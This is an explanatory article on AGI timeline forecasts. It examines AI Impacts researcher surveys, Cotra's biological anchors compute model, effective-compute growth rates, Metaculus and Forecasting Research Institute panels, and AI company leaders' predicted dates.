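*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel called LEAP, defines AGI to cover only "primarily non-physical" occupations. AGI could therefore arrive by that definition while robots still struggle with physical tasks such as handling shirts.

AGI would probably speed up robotics. It could write control software, improve simulators and test thousands of hand designs on a computer before anyone built one. It could also replace the people who operate robots remotely. But robots are slow and clumsy even when human intelligence controls them, because the operator cannot feel what the robot's fingers touch. Better software alone would not solve this problem, so AGI would have to help engineers build better hands.

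New hardware takes time to test. Engineers have to run a finger joint for nearly 14 months to find out whether it lasts 10,000 hours in normal use. They can test many joints at once and increase the load to wear them out faster, but they may then miss faults that appear only in normal use. Training data also takes time to collect. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks. If 10,000 of them practised for 16 hours a day, they would produce about 58 million hours of data a year, far more than human demonstrators could. But Tesla has to build the robots first.

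Factory capacity also limits how quickly robots could replace workers. Tesla has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, and Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* says that replacing 7 million workers would take "a lot of robots". At full speed, the line would take seven years to make enough robots if each replaced one worker, or perhaps three if they worked day and night. A hundred such lines would take ten years to make a billion robots.

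AGI could help plan and run robot factories, and robots could eventually build more robots, which would make growth much faster than in any earlier industry. A humanoid needs far less material than a car, so converted car plants might produce large numbers of humanoids. If AGI arrived around 2030 and governments and investors treated robots as urgent, a billion by the early 2040s would be conceivable. Ten billion by 2040 would leave almost no time to design, test and start producing their hands first.

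## Surveys of AI researchers

Kurzweil, Musk and Brooks each gave a personal view, and two of them had a commercial interest in robots. A survey can gather the views of thousands of researchers, most of whom have less at stake. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take a survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and sent about 20,000 invitations. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants about $50. It kept nearly all the questions the same across the surveys so that changes in the answers would reflect changes of opinion.

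Response rates to AI Impacts' surveys have fallen. Its *FAQ* gives a rate "somewhat higher" than 15% for 2016, about 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023. In December 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, or 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

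### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks half of its survey respondents how likely machines are to have a given capability within 10, 20 and 40 years. It asks the other half how many years it will take for that likelihood to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability against time. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, a common curve for waiting times. If t is the number of years after the survey, its density is

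f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k),

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer chooses k and θ to bring the curve as close as possible to the person's three points. AI Impacts then takes the average of everybody's probabilities for each year.

In this worked example, a researcher gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the middle answers to one of the main questions in 2023, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits them well, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. The example also has two invented colleagues, one who doubles all three waiting times and one who multiplies them by five.

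| Years after the survey | First researcher | Second | Third | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 24% | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% | 19% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% | 50% | 79% | 88% |

If these three people were surveyed in 2023, their 50% dates would be 2043, 2063 and 2123. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% after 40 years, so the headline would be "AI researchers expect it by 2063".

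### The dates

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the dates by which the combined curve reaches 50%. The figures up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

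| Survey | People | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the 2016 survey, researchers forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away. In the 2024 survey, they forecast 18 years. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Adding new venues to the mailing list does not explain the change, since researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Over the same period, the forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their views on particular tasks.

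HLMI is harder to reach than AGI as most people use the term, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. A researcher could therefore expect AGI years before 2042 and still expect HLMI later. Summaries often omit this difference. For example, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard than the survey's.

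The 2023 respondents did not expect superintelligence to follow HLMI quickly. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Two questions about the same event

In every survey, researchers have forecast full automation of occupations at least 56 years after HLMI, even though occupations are made up of tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should not have differed much. The wording or order of the questions must have produced most of the gap.

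In the preprint of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offer several possible reasons for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". But among people who supplied probabilities, the average chance by 2043 was 35% for HLMI and 12% for full automation. Disruption alone would explain that gap only if researchers thought there was about a 65% chance of a catastrophe large enough to stop automation within twenty years, which few people believe.

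A better explanation is that the preceding questions influenced the answers. Respondents first had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgery may make it harder to imagine machines doing everything. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

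Respondents may also have ignored the instructions, either by counting physical work only when the question mentioned occupations or by giving the date when employers would actually replace everyone. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations. He suspects they chose not to think about it too hard.

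Forecasts also depend on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. In 2023, those who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057. The difference was even greater for full automation. The median respondent who supplied years gave it a 50% chance within 70 years, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave it only a 10% chance within 50 years.

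The survey answers look like quick impressions rather than firm beliefs, since they shift by decades when the question is reworded, and the survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many other subjects. Researchers now give earlier dates in response to the same questions, which shows that as a group they expect human-level AI sooner than they used to. The answers are much less useful for judging whether it will arrive closer to 2040 or 2070.

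Another estimate from the survey supports the earlier dates. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the HLMI answer and far from the full-automation answer. Researchers may judge their own areas better than AI as a whole. But the method assumes steady progress, and 60% of them said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

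### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data and merged the two questions into one equally weighted estimate, because in principle they should have the same answer. For each year, he used the median probability, whereas AI Impacts had used the average. He also replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve.

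| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| AI Impacts' method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes from averaging the respondents' probability curves. A sizeable minority thought full automation very unlikely even centuries from now, and the average cannot reach 80% until their curves rise too. How extreme these respondents are has little effect on the median, which starts below the average and later overtakes it, as in the worked example. Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 10% chance of full automation was about 508,000 years.

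Changing the curve made almost no difference overall, although some individual fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gave 99.98%. Adamczewski is confident that the flexible curve is an improvement but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. Merging the two questions is therefore the most important choice, and the case for it is partly about how people use the results. Of seven academic papers that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the full automation date.

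Merging stops people from picking the date they like, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups who understood the question differently, and it may not be what any individual believes. The reanalysis is more informative about disagreement. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Few respondents seem to realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how much their view on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

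### Marking the narrower predictions

The survey also covers dozens of smaller milestones, some of which AI has already reached. A milestone counts as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and download a language model and train it further without help. Both are almost certainly feasible now, judging by METR's tests and the work of OpenAI's research agents, so these forecasts were either about right or up to two years too late. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do that by 2023.

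The forecasts for mathematics were far too late. In 2023 researchers thought it would take until 2045 for AI to prove theorems that top journals would publish. thezvi's *AI #189* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours' computing on each. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the 2024 respondents' date for solving a famous open problem was even later, about 2054.

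In other forecasts, still unresolved, the 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a good machine-learning paper from 2035, install the wiring in a new house from 2040, and research and write a good machine-learning paper from 2042. The wiring may well take that long, given how poorly robots' hands perform today.

Most errors so far have been forecasts that were too late, partly because events before a forecast date can show that the forecast was too late but not that it was too early. The gamma distribution also starts on the day of the survey, so it gives a future date even for something AI can already do. Neither effect could produce a miss of 19 years in mathematics. There is one sign that some forecasts were too early, but the gamma distribution makes it harder to interpret. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.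 The 2016 respondents may have been too optimistic about those tasks, or AI may already have done some of them by the later surveys.

### Who is missing, and what the rest know

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond. If those who expect AGI soon were more likely to respond, the survey's forecast dates would be earlier than those of the whole group contacted. The vague invitation and the payment reduce this risk, and only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

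The known differences in participation mostly make the survey's forecasts later. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others but were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond. More importantly, Portfolio reports that the survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. These researchers see new models months before anyone else. They would probably have given earlier dates, although they also have more reason to believe in their employers' success.

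Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might not forecast well. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting. Like the forecasters Armstrong and Sotala studied, they get no quick feedback on the dates they predict. Most respondents did not foresee what AI would do in mathematics within three years, despite knowing the field.

### A survey of more than 4,000 researchers

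Some social scientists think it is a mistake to ask researchers for dates at all. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that the resulting numbers hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. The paper's own survey, run in June and July 2024, asked about attitudes instead and received 4,260 usable responses from researchers with papers on a preprint website.

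The survey's only question about AGI was whether it is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This fits AI Impacts' results better than it may seem to, since someone who gives AGI an 80% chance this century could reasonably refuse to call it inevitable. But the question did not define AGI or specify a date, so the answers cannot be used to judge whether 2042 is too early or too late. The criticism applies mainly to headlines that quote a single year. AI Impacts asked for probabilities, which allowed Adamczewski to show the disagreement.

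The larger sample is not necessarily better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final data are 4% of the 99,516 invited, and AI Impacts uses the 4% figure when it compares the two surveys.

### Old answers in a fast-moving field

The 2024 survey's results appeared 21 months after researchers gave their answers. Their forecast date for HLMI had moved five years closer in the 14 months since the previous survey. If it kept moving at that rate, a survey in December 2026 would put HLMI in about 2033. Nobody knows whether the rate has held, but a newer and much smaller poll suggests opinion has continued to shift.

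The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought that AGI already existed or would exist by late 2031.

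This definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, and 103 people are too few for a precise estimate. About 52% of the researchers said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both that it needs one and that it will exist within five years. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened. Others may have answered each question without considering the other, as AI Impacts' respondents seem to have done with tasks and occupations.

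## Forecasts from computing power

Survey respondents give dates without showing how they reached them, but other forecasters estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, then work out when somebody will be able to afford that much. Ray Kurzweil made an early attempt by comparing brains with $1,000 computers, but he asked when a machine could match the brain's speed, which leaves out training. Training a neural network takes far more computing than running it, because the network has to process an enormous number of examples before it is useful.

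### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The foundation had $20 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, so its view of when AI would arrive could affect where a lot of money went. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, summarises her method in *Grokking Bioanchors*.

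Cotra measured computing in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she used it to estimate how many operations training would need. Because there is no single right way to count the computing that "trained" the brain, she made several estimates, called them anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training would take | Middle estimate (operations) | Weight |
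|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
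| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Estimates for the lifetime anchor vary widely because the brain's computing speed is uncertain. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds. At Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, the brain has done 2 × 10^25 calculations by that age. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) assumed 10^14 per second, which gives 10^23. That is less than the 3 × 10^23 operations OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was far below human level. Cotra put her middle estimate much higher, at 10^28, because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's, and because a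 low figure would have meant that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, already had a substantial chance of being transformative.

For the neural network anchors, the number of operations is

F × H × D.

F is the number of operations the network performs while taking in as much information as a person does in one second. D is the number of examples needed to train it, which rises with the network's size. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months for planning a scientific project. Cotra considered H the largest source of uncertainty, and her three ranges for it together span a factor of a billion.

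For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that each did as much computing as a nematode worm.

Cotra then estimated how much computing developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Combined with the anchors, these assumptions gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

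### A simplified version

Anyone can do a rough version of this on a calculator. Let R be the number of operations needed with 2020 algorithms and S the number in the largest training run of 2020. Each year the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor p, the efficiency of algorithms by a factor a, and spending by a factor s. The wait is then

years = log(R / S) / log(p × a × s).

The product p × a × s is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

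If *R* is the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34, and *S* is GPT-3's 3 × 10^23, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^11. If prices halve and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.5 years, *p* and *a* are both 1.32. If spending doubles every two years, *s* is 1.41. Effective compute then grows 2.46-fold a year and reaches the anchor in 28 years, in 2048. That is close to Cotra's median, though partly by luck, because this version leaves out the early surge in spending and the later ceilings.

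Now change one rate. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, effective compute grows 5.6-fold and the wait falls to 15 years.

| Anchor | Date at Cotra's rates | Date if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2032 | 2026 |
| Short horizon | 2042 | 2031 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2033 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2038 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2043 |

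At Cotra's rates, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 2.6 years, while the change in the algorithm rate moves the medium-horizon date by 13 years. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution dates are 33 years apart in the first column and 17 in the second.

### Whether brains are a guide to machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, arguing that if the existing approach would not succeed until the 2050s, people would find a better one before then.

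Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) replies that no such replacement has appeared. AI has improved mainly because companies have built giant data centres, as Cotra assumed. The strangest anchors matter little, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The model gives almost the same date with only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days.

This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it does not prove that AGI needs a brain-sized network. The lifetime anchor can already be tested. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 operations, ten times the anchor's middle estimate. Grok 4 did not change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution,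 so the anchor was probably too low. Nobody has yet trained a model large enough to test the other anchors.

Training data may also be scarcer than computing power. Another commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that her median model would need 22 trillion pieces of training data, while one estimate put the public text suitable for training at about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the work, wrote that the framework can accommodate this kind of objection, because someone who expects data to run short can raise the requirement and add a trend for data collection. The reviewer compared the framework to a climate model, which people can improve by correcting its inputs.

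### Which inputs were wrong

In August 2022 Cotra revised her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research. She had previously pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. If automation made AI research ten times faster, ten years of further work would take one. She also put more weight on short horizons because programming gives quick feedback.

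Her starting estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. She also thought that useful products would attract more money for research than her trend lines showed. She warned that social pressure might be affecting her judgement, because over the previous two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

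The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had taken mainly from one paper on image recognition. The paper compared six programs and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computing to match a 2012 program called AlexNet, which meant that the computing needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at transformative AI. Using the paper's rate unchanged would have moved the medium-horizon date in the simplified version from 2048 to 2042. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and AlexNet's task was an easy one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

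In 2025 the analyst John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what AI companies planned next. According to Astral Codex Ten, the assumptions about prices and spending were fairly close, but algorithms had improved about threefold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold. Training runs had also become longer, which the model did not account for. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

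When Crox put the new figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. In the simplified version, growth of 10.7-fold a year similarly moves the medium-horizon date to 2031 and puts the dates for all six anchors between 2024 and 2037.

Cotra's method therefore did better than the date she derived from it. But someone using it in 2020 could not have known which rate would turn out wrong, and the stated uncertainty was too small. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model used single values for the rates of progress in prices and algorithms when it should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, a date many forecasters now treat as a central estimate.

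### How fast effective compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives separate growth rates for the largest training runs and for chip sales. Its *Publications* page gives spending figures for two companies. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), is the source for the last two rows of the table.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
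|---|---|
| Computing used to train the leading language models | 5-fold |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold to 6-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these to measure. The lower figure comes mostly from older studies, and the higher one from a 2025 study of modern models. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a December 2025 blog post, argues for a much faster rate, but only for matching results that another model has already achieved. One commenter thought the post's method overstated the rate but agreed that threefold was too low.

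In November, Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated that effective compute is growing at least tenfold a year (Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*). The June report shows the sum, which multiplies growth in computing per dollar, investment and algorithmic efficiency:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

Genewein and his co-authors round this down to ten and warn that the true rate could be significantly higher or lower. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. iXBT's *Что будет после AGI*, a Russian news report on the November essay, also gives a more cautious estimate that allows for physical and economic limits. On that estimate, the number of AI agents the world could run would grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold in ten years.

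"At least" tenfold growth a year may be too strong a claim for the world's AI computing as a whole. Genewein's first two factors imply that hardware capacity grows 3.75-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figure for chip sales is only 2.5-fold, including improvements in the chips. At that rate, algorithms would have to improve fourfold a year for the total to grow tenfold, which is possible but faster than Genewein's calculation assumes. For the largest training runs, however, tenfold is too low, because computing grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, which together make fifteenfold.

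### Why growth may slow around 2030

According to a popular argument, AGI will arrive either by the early 2030s or much later. *METR Time Horizons* describes a version that some people inside AI companies used to give. In this version, AI has advanced largely because companies keep buying more chips. After 2030 each further step would cost trillions of dollars, so this growth would have to slow, and many years of smaller improvements to chips and models would follow. Companies also need power stations to run the chips and factories to make them, and these take years to build however much money is available.

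If each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of being the one that produces AGI, then the chance of AGI arriving is 10% a year while effective compute grows tenfold a year. If growth then slows to tenfold every three years, the chance drops to a little over 3% a year. A forecaster who reasons this way puts a lot of probability on the next few years and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades.

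Anthropic's spending shows why the present pace cannot last. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If that rate kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $300 billion early in 2028, which is about 1% of American output and Cotra's ceiling for a single training run. It would reach about $10 trillion in 2030, roughly a third of what the American economy now produces.

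The industry as a whole is further from its limits. If the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending on chips is growing only about 1.7-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply spending by about eight, which would be very expensive but not absurd. Anthropic's 256-fold growth would have to come partly from taking a larger share of the world's chips.

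The largest training runs face the same problem. The computing they use is growing twice as fast as chip sales, so their share of the world's AI computing doubles roughly every year. If the largest run used 3% of the total today, the largest run in about five years would need all of it. Developers can delay this by training for longer, but the fivefold growth has to end even if they don't cut their budgets.

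Data-centre construction had shown no slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI's November figures show computing capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year. Genewein and his co-authors think effective compute could credibly grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, given investment in power generation and in data centres that draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected the growth of computing to start slowing around 2029. Todd predicted in March 2025 that the four main sources of progress, including larger training runs, would keep working through 2028, and reported in October 2026 that all four still were. Planned data centres are weaker evidence than finished ones, since companies can cancel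 them if investors lose confidence.

The evidence that the largest training runs will slow down around 2030 is therefore stronger than the evidence that AGI will arrive "much later". If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips and threefold gains from algorithms would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, but AI may be doing much of the research by then.

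Suppose that at the end of 2030 AGI still needs a thousand times more effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers would reach that level at the end of 2033. With flat spending and threefold gains from algorithms, they would reach it in the middle of 2035. The date would move to about the end of 2040 only if those gains also fell back to the 1.32-fold rate that Cotra assumed.

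## Expert panels, prediction sites and company heads scored against results

Critics could test Cotra's forecast within five years because it rested on growth rates that other people measure. Panels, prediction sites and company heads mostly offer judgements instead of models. But many also predict test scores, revenues and other results that become known within a year or two, and enough of those results are now known to show who underestimated the pace of progress and who overestimated it.

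### The Metaculus question

Metaculus put its AGI question online in August 2020, and anyone can answer it. About 1,800 people had done so by March 2026. A single system must meet four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, gives in full:

1. It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to unmask it.
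2. It controls a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions.
3. It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each.

The copy also requires at least 75% in every exam subject, a condition that Metaculus had removed by March 2026. Developers don't have to demonstrate their system if they can state credibly and confidently that it meets the conditions. That rule may matter because few AI companies have a reason to teach a system to build model cars.

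In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put general AI about 50 years away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median later moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030 and a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, which has now passed. The median then moved later, to 2033, in February 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from 15 March, shows September 2032. Manifold shows 2036, but that is an average, which a few very late guesses pull up.

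A crowd's median forecast can move because its members change their minds or because new members join. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) rules out the second cause by following the same 13 people, each of whom has published at least two dated forecasts. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Several, including Dario Amodei, moved theirs later in 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The project's chart is rough because the 13 do not all mean the same thing by AGI. Its compiler also had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges, according to a longer version of the same work, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

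### The 2022 tournament and LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute selects its forecasters rather than letting anyone take part. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and debating them in stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). About half were experts, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, mostly on politics and economics.

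The 33 superforecasters who answered gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, on the Metaculus definition, according to 80,000 Hours. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and some of their forecasts about the growth of computing have already proved wrong. In 2023, Samotsvety, another group of superforecasters who had studied AI much more closely, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. They may have known more, but people who already expect a lot from AI may also be more likely to study it closely.

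The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and, for comparison, members of the public since mid-2025. Its definition of AGI leaves out robots. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so the forecast includes any time the panel takes to be convinced.

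When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
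|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so saying that they expect it by 2050 would put the date several years too early. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives about 40% by 2047. That is well above the 25% by 2048 that the tournament's superforecasters gave four years earlier, though the definitions differ.

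The panel also compared how important AI will be by 2040 with the importance of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter more than electricity within fourteen years, although the median expert expects AGI much later.

### What company heads and their critics expect

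Company heads give much earlier dates than LEAP does. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) has the newest forecast from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (CNA) has the date from his co-founder Shane Legg. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research) quotes Anthropic's official forecast, which repeats that of its chief executive, Amodei. *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* (NDTV) covers Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives his own view in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026).

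| Who | When they said it | What is to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, which he defined in January as every mental ability people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | September 2026 | "Minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", which matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
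| Altman | February 2026 | "Superintelligence", with no precise test | Within two years |
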